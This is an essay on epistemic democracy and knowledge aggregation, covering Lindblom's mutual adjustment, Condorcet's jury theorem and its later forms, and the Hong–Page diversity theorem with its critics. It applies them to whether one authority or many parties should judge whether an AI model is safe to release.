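# Epistemic democracy results as tests of pluralist knowledge aggregation

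## What it means for many decision-makers to know more than one

Pluralist knowledge aggregation is the pooling of what many separate decision-makers know, without a central body that collects it and decides for all. Pluralists hold that a society that works this way often decides better than one that leaves its questions to a single authority. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have tried to state when that is true. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem concerns majority votes, and Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem concerns groups whose members approach a problem in different ways. Defenders of epistemic democracy, the view that democratic procedures are valuable partly because they tend to reach correct decisions, now cite both theorems.

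The dispute arises in practice when, for example, someone must judge whether a company's new AI model is safe to release. A single national authority could collect all the test results and rule for everyone. Alternatively, the company, its rivals, several government agencies and several states could each reach a judgment and act on it.

In 2026 the United States is closer to having many separate judges of AI models than a single one. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies decide for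 themselves which of their models are dangerous. It would have federal agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and independent examiners check each company's safeguards. Would such an authority judge a new model better than the separate parties do now?

### Lindblom's case for mutual adjustment

In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), the Yale economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom gave pluralists their most developed argument that partisans who merely respond to one another's moves can bring more knowledge to bear on policy than a central planner can. He called this process partisan mutual adjustment. Other pluralists had mostly valued it as a guard against concentrated power, but Lindblom asked whether it also led to more rational choices.

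Lindblom had set out the reasons a few years earlier in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom 1961), using the US federal budget as his main case. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings to many thousands more. No person or committee could make all the comparisons needed for a true overview of the budget. Dividing the work among subordinates helps only partly, because someone at the top must still fit the pieces together, and the subordinates develop their own goals and slant the information they pass up.

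Every decision-maker therefore leaves out things that matter. Lindblom's central claim is that this does not have to cause harm, as long as someone else attends to what each one neglects. He imagined a president who wants a large highway programme for defence, traffic and economic growth. The president's advisers ignore the toll-road authorities, who speak up for themselves when the plan reaches Congress. The advisers also ignore the churches. Years later, clergy notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to win them back, which they can do without tracing the problem to the highways.

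This kind of coordination is a by-product of how parties deal with one another. A party may ignore its effects on others and leave them to react, avoid provoking them, or bargain and obstruct. Nobody has to hold all the facts or agree with anyone else about goals. Pedestrians on a busy pavement coordinate in much the same way, with no one directing them. Education Evolving's *Resisting Comprehensive Action* distinguishes mutual adjustment from decentralisation, because a decentralised organisation still has a centre, whereas in mutual adjustment information passes directly among independent parties.

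Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had made a related point about economies. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship, and is lost when converted into statistics for a central board. Prices let the person on the spot act on that knowledge while coordinating with everyone else. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might command *scientific* knowledge best. This matters for AI because evidence about a model's dangers is partly laboratory science and partly knowledge of what particular people do with the model. Some sceptics in Hayek's tradition have since turned his argument against democratic government, and Greenwood (2025), in *Intelligent Democracy*, reviews Jonathan Benson's reply to them.

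Lindblom offered his main claims as hypotheses and admitted that, for lack of research, nobody could yet say when adjustment goes well and when it goes badly. Henry Rowen, then an assistant director of the US Bureau of the Budget, accepted Lindblom's description of government but doubted his praise of it. Rowen argued in *Bargaining and Analysis in Government* that those with the most bargaining power may not have the best information. The Bureau of Public Roads clearly had the power to reshape cities through its urban highways, but it may not have known enough to do it well. Partisans can also argue about the wrong thing. American debates over Soviet bombers, and later over missiles, focused on how many each side had and largely left out how vulnerable the forces were to attack.

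Rowen's worry largely applies to AI too. The company that can release a model has great power over the outcome, and it may or may not know the most about the harm. There are examples on both sides, and more of them would probably not settle the matter. The theorems help because their conditions are exact, so we can check whether a given set of actors meets them.

### The terms

A family may vote on which of two roads to the airport is quicker because voting is fair, or because five people's memories of the traffic are a better guide than one person's. The second reason is the idea behind epistemic democracy, which List and Goodin (2001) contrast with procedural democracy in *Epistemic Democracy*. Epistemic democrats want a vote to track a truth that exists whether or not anyone votes. Pure proceduralists hold that there is no such truth, and that an outcome is right because a proper procedure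 produced it.

Competence is the probability that a decision-maker judges a question of a given kind correctly. A mechanic who correctly diagnoses eight engine faults in ten has a competence of 0.8 on engine faults, but might be right less than half the time on electrical faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives an example in which people are right about guilt in most trials but wrong in most of the trials where a lying witness seems honest.

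Two cashiers who count the same till separately make independent judgments if a mistake by one gives no reason to expect a mistake by the other. Suppose each miscounts on one night in ten. If their judgments are independent, both miscount on about one night in a hundred, so the second count is a good check on the first.

If every miscount instead comes from banknotes that stick together, both cashiers go wrong on the same nights, one in ten, and the second count adds nothing. The sticky notes are a common cause, a shared influence that makes several judgments right or wrong together. This is easy to miss because the cashiers never spoke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes but leaves shared evidence and shared methods in place, and even the heat of the room can impair everyone's judgment at once. Some theorems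 therefore require only that judgments be independent given certain facts. If we know whether the notes were sticky that night, one cashier's mistake may give us no further information about the other's count.

A decision rule turns separate judgments into an outcome, and different rules can turn the same judgments into different outcomes. Suppose one of three flatmates thinks last week's soup has gone off and the other two do not. They will keep the soup if they decide by majority vote or if throwing it out requires everyone's agreement, but they will throw it out if any one of them can make that decision alone.

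### A right answer apart from the decision

Competence and independence are both about being right, so they have meaning only if something other than the decision itself makes a judgment right or wrong. In a trial, whether the defendant committed the crime depends on what the defendant did, and the jurors' votes cannot change that.

If whatever the majority decided were correct by definition, a majority of three would always be correct, and so would a majority of three hundred. A single judge whose rulings were correct by definition would always be correct too. No arrangement could then do better than any other, so there would be no point in arguing over whether one authority or many should decide. Landemore (2012) defends democracy on epistemic grounds in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, and accepts that every such defence needs a standard of correctness that does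 not depend on the procedure.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the facts that make an answer correct can be logical, empirical or moral. Even a moral standard that a society constructed for itself can serve, provided it did so before making the decision. No one ever has to learn the correct answer. Vague questions cause more trouble in practice. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and we can't tell what a correct vote would be until someone specifies which.

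The question "Is this model safe to release?" is vague in this way. One agency may be thinking of stolen bank data and another of a biological weapon, and calling a model safe involves an unstated judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A more precise question is whether this version of the model, with these safeguards, would enable somebody within a year to carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed. The answer is hard to find, but it doesn't depend on who asks. The question has to specify the version because a company that expects a test may tighten its safeguards beforehand, and two agencies that test a month apart may be judging different things.

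Lindblom thought that in many circumstances people need no test of a wise policy beyond the process that produced it: "we argue the superiority of the outcome from the process". An epistemic theorem can neither support nor refute that part of his view. But he also suggested that even when everybody shares the same values and a problem is simply too complex for any person or committee to grasp, it may be better to divide the problem among partisans. This reads as a claim about solving the problem well, so the theorems can bear on it. Rowen thought such problems were common, since nearly everyone wants to avoid nuclear war and some spacecraft designs do work better than others. Questions about whether an AI model would enable a catastrophe seem to be largely of this type, because hardly any of the parties wants one.

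### How a theorem serves as a test

For a certain kind of question and voting procedure, a jury theorem states how a group's chance of being right depends on its size if the individuals satisfy the theorem's premises. We can use the theorem as a test by checking those premises against actual decision-makers, such as five agencies that each judge the same model. If the premises all hold, the conclusion follows, so we don't have to wait for a track record of good decisions.

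If a premise in one argument for pluralism fails, the pluralist loses that argument, but its conclusion may still be true. For example, five agencies that all rely on one company's test results are not independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires. They might still do better than a single authority for Lindblom's reason, that each looks for harms the others neglect, but that is a separate argument and would need its own evidence.

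Large groups make mistakes, sometimes terrible ones. Some versions of the jury theorem imply that a large enough group is practically certain to be right, so at least one of their premises must be false of such groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading these versions as arguments against their own premises.

When the alternative is a central authority with better staff and access to everybody's data, a pluralist also has to show that the group does better than that authority, not just better than its own average member.

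AI labs, agencies and states rarely vote. In September 2026 the White House wanted an American review of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examined them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute would not get access to the models, according to reports, and this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). This is closer to the pattern Lindblom described than to a jury, where every juror's judgment is counted. One government's request kept another from forming a judgment from its own tests, at least for the time being.

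Anyone who applies a voting theorem to such actors therefore needs to justify doing so. One way is to show that the adjustment has the same effect as counting votes, for example because companies hold a model back whenever most of the bodies that tested it object. Another is to drop majority voting and work from the rule actually in force, which may be that any one company can release a model on its own. A more modest option is to apply the theorem only to groups that count votes, such as a panel of evaluators deciding on its recommendation.

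Mutual adjustment also makes the independence assumption harder to meet. Even the jury theorems that require independence only conditional on certain facts assume that votes do not influence one another, whereas Lindblom's partisans rely on influencing one another. This may not rule out applying the theorems, because people can discuss the evidence and then vote in secret without copying anyone's vote. For AI, much therefore depends on what the parties share. If a British agency sends its raw test results to an American one, both can still judge for themselves, although the shared results could mislead them both. If it sends only a verdict and the American agency adopts it, their agreement reflects only one judgment.

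## Condorcet's jury theorem and its later forms

Condorcet's jury theorem is the strongest argument for the value of group size in itself, because it gives a reason to trust a large group with no experts, even if each member is only slightly more likely than chance to be right.

In *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions* (1785), Condorcet asked when the majority decision of an assembly or tribunal is probably true, as Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) recount in *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet*. Readers largely forgot the work in the nineteenth century. Duncan Black, who rediscovered it for political science in 1958, doubted that elections have a correct answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

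The theorem concerns a choice between two alternatives, one of which is correct. An odd number of people vote, and the majority wins. Each person has the same probability p of voting correctly, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises whenever two more voters join, and it approaches certainty as the group grows.

The chance that k particular people are right and everyone else is wrong is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) ways to choose those k people. The majority is right if at least m people are, where m = (n + 1)/2, so its reliability is

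P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n.

If three voters each have a competence of 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 0.432, since this can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.144. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

| Voters | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.7 |
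|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.648 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.683 | 0.837 |
| 7 | 0.290 | 0.710 | 0.874 |
| 11 | 0.247 | 0.753 | 0.922 |

With 101 voters, a competence of 0.6 gives a majority that is right about 98% of the time. More competent voters can reach that level in a much smaller group. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) note in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that a majority of thirteen voters with a competence of 0.8 is right more than 99% of the time. As the 0.4 column shows, when voters are wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At a competence of exactly 0.5, the number of voters makes no difference.

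The approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers. As independent votes accumulate, the share that are correct settles near p, the chance that each vote is correct. If p is 0.6, the majority fails only when that share falls to 0.5 or less, which becomes ever less likely as the group grows. Mathematicians already knew this law in Condorcet's day, so *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) credits Condorcet with the other half of the theorem, that a larger group always does better.

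That half needs a separate argument. When two voters join a group, they can change the result only if it hung on a single vote. They rescue a group that was wrong by one vote if both newcomers are right, and they spoil a group that was right by one vote if both are wrong. Writing q for 1 − p, we can simplify a formula from Grofman and colleagues to

P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) (pq)ᵐ (p − q).

The gain is positive whenever p is greater than q. Starting from one voter of competence 0.6, it is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which is the step from 0.600 to 0.648 in the table. The newcomers know no more than the first voter. The group does better because people who err independently often outvote one another's mistakes.

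The theorem also extends beyond two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Goodin showed that if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the option with the most votes is almost certainly correct in a large enough group. With four options, it is enough for each voter to have a 28% chance of choosing the right one and a 24% chance of choosing each of the others.

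Numerical estimates can work similarly. At a cattle fair in 1906, people wrote down their guesses of an ox's slaughtered weight, and the English statistician Francis Galton found that the median guess was within 0.8% of the truth. Galton saw the median as a kind of majority verdict, since most guessers would have thought any other figure too high or too low.

### Why separate votes still go wrong together

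The figures in the table apply only if jurors' errors are independent, and they nearly always aren't, because jurors share evidence. People who never see one another's votes can still make the same mistake, like the two cashiers with the sticky banknotes. The correlation is usually positive, because if one juror turns out to be right, the evidence was probably sound, and so the next juror was probably right too.

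The correct answer can itself be a common cause. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, all the jurors are more likely to be right when the defendant is guilty. Learning that one of them was right then makes guilt somewhat more likely, which makes it more likely that the others were right too.

The usual way to repair the theorem's independence assumption is to hold fixed the causes that jurors' votes share. Among trials with the same evidence, the same heat in the courtroom and the same truth about the defendant's guilt, only factors particular to individual jurors still vary, such as who slept badly or who stopped listening during the testimony.

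The conditional jury theorem builds on this idea. It assumes that votes are independent given the facts, which can include every common cause, and that each voter's competence is above one half whatever those facts are. It then follows, as in Condorcet's theorem, that larger groups do better and very large ones are almost certainly right.

But the competence premise has become much more demanding, because it now requires jurors to be right more often than not even in trials where the evidence is misleading. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, imagines an innocent defendant who cries "I am guilty" in court to protect the real murderer. Most attentive jurors will convict. Their competence in such trials may be 0.1, and a larger jury makes the wrong verdict more likely.

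Dietrich concludes that we cannot justify both premises at once. People who defend the competence premise tend to have in mind a whole class of cases, most with honest witnesses and sound evidence, while people who defend independence tend to have in mind a single case with its evidence fixed. Both may be right about the cases they have in mind, but the theorem needs its two premises to hold under the same notion of probability.

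In a single case, we can't tell whether the voters are competent. Suppose the evidence strongly suggests guilt, so that each juror has a 90% chance of voting to convict. Each juror's competence is then 0.9 if the defendant is guilty and 0.1 if not, so we can't determine their competence without already knowing whether the defendant is guilty.

Competence is a reasonable assumption across a class of cases. Dietrich points out that systematic incompetence would be unstable, since anyone who noticed it could do better by reversing all their judgments. But the evidence varies from case to case, so the independence assumption is false. If we learned that 99 of the first 100 voters had got an answer wrong, we would suspect misleading evidence and expect the next voter to get it wrong too.

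A majority would be more reliable if each new voter brought new evidence instead of another reading of the old evidence. Doctors who each run their own test for a virus come close to this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that something in the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable together. On many political questions, the evidence is also limited and may not settle the matter even for an ideal reader.

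Rare truths cause another difficulty. The encyclopedia's example is a climate panel that must judge whether temperatures will rise by 2.3 degrees. The panel will usually say no and usually be right. But when the figure is correct, its members will probably miss it, so their competence *given that fact* is low. Similarly, if one model in twenty is dangerous, an examiner who passes every model has a competence of 0.95 but never catches a dangerous one.

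### A ceiling on what crowds can know

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) respond with a theorem whose premises are easier to believe. They still assume that votes are independent given the facts, but require only that voters tend to be competent, meaning that for every e, a competence of ½ + e is at least as probable as one of ½ − e. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as probable as one of 0.3. They also still assume that all voters have the same competence on any given question.

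Under these premises, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability approaches a limit that is normally below certainty. The limit is the probability that the evidence favours the correct answer, plus half the probability that it favours neither side, since even a very large group does no better than chance in that case. If the evidence favours the correct answer in 70% of cases, the wrong answer in 20% and neither in 10%, the limit is 75%.

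Suppose instead that the evidence is sound in 80% of cases, where each voter has a competence of 0.7, and misleading in the other 20%, where each has a competence of 0.3. A single voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. A majority of seven is right 87.4% of the time when the evidence is sound and 12.6% of the time when it is misleading, or about 72% overall. A majority of 101 is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right almost 80% of the time overall. No crowd of such voters can exceed 80%.

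Someone who knew only that each voter was right 62% of the time, and who applied Condorcet's original theorem, would expect a majority vote to be right about 75% of the time with seven voters and 99% with 101. Applying the theorem this way is a mistake that does little harm for small groups, but for large ones it hides nearly all of the remaining risk that the majority is wrong.

A larger group is more reliable in this example because sound evidence is four times as common as misleading evidence. Going from one voter to three raises reliability by 8.4 percentage points when the evidence is sound and lowers it by the same amount when the evidence is misleading, so the overall gain is about five points.

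Better evidence can raise the limit on a group's accuracy, although adding voters cannot. If discussion or training helped voters recognize half of the misleading cases, the limit would rise from 80% to 90%. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore give a role to deliberation and education, which seem inessential in the classical theorem because large crowds are already almost infallible.

The ceiling would also apply to a central authority that was no better at spotting misleading evidence. But an authority that had other evidence and was right in 85% of cases would outperform any number of the voters in this example. The theorem does not rule out such an authority, because it compares large groups with smaller groups of the same kind of people.

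Even the weaker competence premise can fail. Suppose voters have a competence of 0.9 on the 60% of questions that are easy and 0.4 on the 40% that are tricky. The premise is false here because a competence of 0.4 is common and a competence of 0.6 never occurs. A single voter is right 70% of the time. Majority voting raises this to 72.4% with three voters, but accuracy then falls to 72.2% with five and 71.4% with seven. It falls because three voters already get nearly all the easy questions right, while adding more makes the majority wrong more often on the tricky ones. A very large crowd gets only the easy questions right, so its accuracy is 60%, well below the single voter's.

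Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, found the same pattern more generally. In their simulations and mathematical analyses, moderately sized groups were often the most accurate across a realistic range of easy and difficult tasks. They suggest this may explain why real committees rarely have more than 40 members. The abstract of a later version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), lists elections with surprising outcomes and sudden turns in financial trends as real examples of tricky tasks.

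A pluralist who relies on the competence-sensitive theorem has to show both that the average record is good and that misleading evidence is no more common than sound evidence of the same strength.

### When some members know less than others

All three theorems assume that everyone is equally competent on a given question. Without that assumption, adding people can make a group worse.

If two colleagues, each with a competence of 0.6, join an examiner with a competence of 0.9 who had been working alone, and the three decide by majority vote, the error rate more than doubles, from 0.1 to 0.208. The majority is right if the examiner is right and at least one colleague agrees, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756, or if the examiner is wrong and both colleagues are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. The total is 0.792. Adding two more such colleagues lowers it slightly,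 to 0.786. Reliability then rises as more join, but it takes more than thirty such colleagues to get back to 0.9.

*The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* (Feld and Grofman, 1984) gives a formula for how adding two members changes a group's accuracy, based on how often they would correct a wrong majority decision and how often they would overturn a right one. If the existing members are all equally competent, and the two newcomers are as competent as each other, the group becomes more accurate only if the square of each newcomer's odds of being right exceeds an existing member's odds.

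If a group's members each have a competence of 0.9, their odds of being right are nine to one, and two newcomers need odds better than three to one, or a competence above 0.75, to improve its decisions. If the existing members have a competence of 0.7, two newcomers need only a little over 0.60. Two newcomers with a competence between 0.61 and 0.70 would therefore lower that group's average but still improve its decisions. Grofman and colleagues call this result "Stupidity Can Sometimes Be Offset by Numbers".

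In other cases there is a best committee size, and adding members beyond it makes the majority less reliable. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes this as a conflict between the benefit of larger numbers and the dilution of average ability. In an extreme case, where each new member's chance of being right is closer to one half than the last's and the decline is fast enough, the majority's reliability can also sink towards one half.

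Owen and colleagues generalise Condorcet's theorem to any distribution of competence. If average competence stays above one half, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the average is above one half. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three people with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Their average is 0.52, but their majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two weaker members are often both wrong and outvote the third.

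Feld and Grofman prove, however, that spreading competence more unequally around the same average cannot make a majority less reliable, as long as nobody is worse than a coin flip. If three people are each right five times in six, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If two people never err and a third flips a coin, their average is the same, but their majority is always right. An unequal jury needs several above-average members to match an equal jury's average competence, and *More, better or different?* (2024) explains that their influence outweighs that of the weak members.

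A pluralist might still worry that the group's best member would do better alone. Grofman and colleagues report that, in a model where competence follows a bell-shaped distribution, the majority tends to beat the best member when average competence is low. When the average is between 0.59 and 0.77, the majority does so only in groups of up to about eleven people. They caution that these results need some qualification.

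The best member is useful only if we can identify that person. Two replies to the worry start from our ignorance of who is most competent. One is to choose members at random from a pool of people who are each more likely than not to be right, so that larger groups are not less competent on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that larger groups are then more reliable again. The other is that any test for excluding people, such as a university degree, may be a poor guide to competence, so using it could remove some of the better judges.

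Sometimes we can estimate competence without knowing the right answers. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to mark a true-or-false exam without an answer key, by scoring each person on how often they agree with the majority. The method relies on independent errors. If most people share a mistake, it gives a low score to the few who avoided it.

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) treats voters' competences as uncertain and examines how likely it is that a large majority will be right. The theorem's conclusion holds almost surely or almost never, depending on which way the prior evidence about competence leans. We therefore cannot assume that it holds for a group of unknown people, though suitable weights on the votes can make it hold for almost any group.

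### How often a good panel looks divided

Someone outside a group usually sees the votes but not the truth, and may take disagreement as a sign that the group has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how much disagreement to expect from a group that satisfies all of Condorcet's assumptions. They had in mind people asking several AI models the same question, but the same mathematics applies to jurors or agencies.

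They call a panel visibly split if at least two members vote on each side. A lone dissenter doesn't count, because one member's mistake could explain it. For n independent advisers with competence p, the probability of a split is

1 − qⁿ⁻¹(np + q) − pⁿ⁻¹(nq + p).

The two terms after the 1 are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink towards zero as n grows, so a large panel of imperfect advisers is almost certain to split. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits in about 61% of cases.

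As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. Which approaches certainty faster depends on whether p is above or below 0.8. Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a nearly unanimous panel by roughly p, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq). These factors are equal when p = 4q, which gives p = 0.8. At or above this accuracy, a correct majority is more likely than a split at every panel size. Below it, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, first with 6 advisers at an accuracy of 0.6, with 14 at 0.7 and with 32 at 0.75. Even then, the majority continues to become more reliable as the panel grows, and most split panels reach the right answer.

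The 0.8 boundary applies to the ideal case, and average accuracy alone is not enough to apply it to a real panel. Sasahara and colleagues considered a panel in which half the advisers had an accuracy of 0.999 and the other half 0.55. The average was about 0.77, below the boundary, but a correct majority was still more likely than a split at every size they checked, up to 400 advisers.

The rate of splits also does not indicate which side tends to be right, because advisers who are right 30% of the time split exactly as often as advisers who are right 70% of the time. Agreement can also be misleading when advisers' errors are correlated. In simulations with fourteen advisers at 70% accuracy and strongly correlated errors, the panel was unanimously wrong on about one question in 66. With independent errors, the rate would be about one in twenty million.

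The probability that the majority is right also depends on its margin. Under independence, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/q and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel. With fourteen advisers at an accuracy of 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time before anyone sees the votes. If the panel then splits 8–6, six votes on each side cancel, leaving two for the majority. The odds that the majority is right are then (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84.5%.

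Only the margin matters in this calculation. A 51–49 vote among a hundred such advisers would justify the same confidence, and so would a panel of two who agreed. If fourteen equally good and independent examiners split 8–6 in favour of releasing an AI model, the split would not be evidence that the panel had malfunctioned. But the chance that the majority was wrong would have risen from about 6% to almost 16%, which may be too high for a dangerous model.

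## The Hong–Page theorem, its proof and the objections to it

Condorcet's voters choose between given answers. Often the hard part is finding a good answer at all, and people searching for one can build on each other's work. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that in such a search, a mix of methods can matter more than individual skill. If they are right, pluralists have a reason that the jury theorems don't give them to prefer a random group to a group of the best problem solvers.

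Hong and Page imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for work on a hard problem. The scores run from 60% to 90%, so all the applicants are capable. The organisation can hire twenty of the top scorers or twenty applicants at random. Hong and Page say they provide conditions under which the random twenty are the better choice, and they sum up the result as "diversity trumps ability". By diversity they mean cognitive diversity, or differences in how people represent and search a problem, not differences in their values or identity.

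### The model and its assumptions

The model starts with a finite set X of possible solutions, such as designs for a petrol engine, and a function V, called the landscape, that gives each solution a value between 0 and 1, such as the engine's efficiency. Each solver starts from some design and keeps improving it until no change the solver knows how to make would improve it further. An engineer who only adjusts the fuel mixture will stop once the mixture is good, even if the valves are wrong.

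Hong and Page describe a solver by a perspective (a way of representing solutions) and a heuristic, which determines which alternatives the solver considers from any given solution. The theorem uses only the result of the search, a function φ that takes each starting point x to a stopping point φ(x). A solver's ability is the average value of V at its stopping points, where every starting point has a positive probability. When one member of a group gets stuck, another continues from there, and the group stops only when no member can move the solution.

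Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists eleven assumptions behind the theorem, several of which the original paper leaves unstated. They come to this:

- All solvers share the same value function V, so they never disagree about which of two solutions is better.
- Exactly one solution, x*, has the highest value, and no two solutions have the same value.
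- A solver never makes things worse: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x.
- A solver who searches again from a stopping point gets no further: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- The problem is difficult, in that no solver reaches x* from every starting point.
- The solvers are diverse, in that for every solution other than x*, at least one of them can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average than all the others.
- Members of a group take turns until all of them are stuck at the same point.
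- There are unlimited copies of each solver, and anyone forming a group may pick the same solver repeatedly.

The theorem compares N₁ solvers drawn at random with the N₁ individually ablest solvers from a separate, larger random draw of N. With probability one, there are sizes N₁ and N for which the random group does better than the selected group.

### Four solutions and three solvers

Romaniega gives a small example that satisfies all the assumptions. It has four solutions, and the best is d. The table shows where each solver stops from each starting point.

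| Starting point | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

Solver 1 is the best individual but gets stuck at b, and so does any group made up only of copies of solver 1. If solver 2 joins instead, solver 1 can move from a to b, solver 2 from b to c, and solver 1 from c to d. We can work out every pairing in the same way.

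| Group | From a | From b | From c | From d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of copies of solver 1 | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | d | d | d | d | 1.00 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | c | c | c | d | 0.8125 |

Solver 3 is as able as solver 2, but adds nothing to solver 1 because solvers 1 and 3 both get stuck at b. The two weaker solvers together outperform solver 1, averaging 0.8125 (last row). They never get from c to d, but they are much better than solver 1 at getting out of a and b. Romaniega is therefore mistaken in remarking that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform it in this example.

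### Why the random group wins

Suppose we draw ten solvers at random from these three types, each equally likely. The group will find d from every starting point if it contains at least one copy each of solvers 1 and 2, which happens about 96.5% of the time. If we instead draw a hundred solvers and keep the ten best, about a third of the hundred will be copies of solver 1, so the ten best will almost certainly all be copies of solver 1, whose average is 0.75.

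The general proof has the same two halves. Let m be the probability of drawing the rarest type of solver. At any solution other than x*, at least one type can make progress, so a randomly drawn solver is stuck there with probability at most 1 − m. All n members of a group are stuck there with probability at most (1 − m)ⁿ. The probability that any of the non-optimal solutions traps the whole group is therefore at most

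(|X| − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ,

where |X| is the number of solutions. This shrinks to zero as n grows. A group with no such trap must end at x*, since each move raises the value and there are only finitely many solutions.

For the other half, the law of large numbers guarantees that a large enough pool contains at least N₁ copies of the single best solver. The N₁ best members of the pool are then all copies of that solver, so together they perform exactly as well as one copy, which by assumption sometimes fails.

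### Thompson's objections

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Thompson (2014) attacks the theorem and its use in debates about university admissions and hiring. Thompson first points out that Hong and Page mistakenly did not require different solutions to have different values. Their informal summary says that for every non-optimal solution, someone can find an improvement, but their formal condition requires only that someone move to a different solution, φ(x) ≠ x.

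Thompson's counterexample has four solutions, a, b, c and d, with values 1, 2, 2 and 3. Solver 1 goes from a to d but is stuck at b and c. Solver 2 goes from a or b to c, and solver 3 goes from a or c to b. At least one solver moves away from each non-optimal solution, as the formal condition requires. But once a group is at b or c, solvers 2 and 3 send it back and forth between the two. No group does better than solver 1 alone, so the theorem as originally stated is false.

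Page replied in a 2015 letter that the counterexample violated a condition in his book *The Difference*, which required somebody to locate a solution of higher value. According to Romaniega, the book does not contain that wording. It requires only that no solution except the best be a "local optimum" for every solver. The disagreement may come partly from that term, which Hong and Page use in two ways. Early in their paper, a local optimum is a solution from which the solver finds nothing better. Later it is any solution at which the solver's search stops. The book's condition excludes the counterexample only under the first definition.

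Daniel Kuehn, who defended the theorem in 2017, called the problem a "mathematical hiccup" that a simple tie-breaking rule would fix, since people who are indifferent between two options still choose one. Romaniega answers that such a rule would only settle whether the group stays at b or c, and nobody at either point knows the way to d. Kuehn's repair therefore fails, but the theorem can be corrected by writing the informal condition into it and requiring a strict improvement. Because the error is easy to correct, it can't be the main reason to reject the theorem.

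Thompson's more damaging complaint is that the corrected theorem is nearly trivial. Its premises imply that the best solver sometimes fails, that copies of the best solver do no better than one, and that all the solvers together always succeed. It follows immediately that all the solvers together beat copies of the best one. The probability theory only ensures that the random group contains every solver it needs and that the selected group contains only copies of the best solver.

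Thompson illustrates this by assigning six solvers to the faces of a die. Fifty throws will very probably include all six solvers, and 10,000 throws will include the best solver more than fifty times. The theorem then implies that fifty solvers drawn from the six will probably outperform the best fifty of 10,000 drawn from the same six, who are all copies of the best solver. No employer hires this way. In Hong and Page's story of 1,000 applicants, a random group would need about 7,500 members on average to include every applicant, and most would be duplicates. The theorem does not cover a group of twenty different people chosen from a thousand.

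Thompson slightly overstates the point by describing the random group as the whole pool, because the proof needs only enough solvers to beat the best one. In Romaniega's example, the group can do without solver 3. But the selected group does consist of copies of one solver, which is a serious problem for the conclusion that a random group beats a group of *different* experts.

### Is an obvious theorem a bad one?

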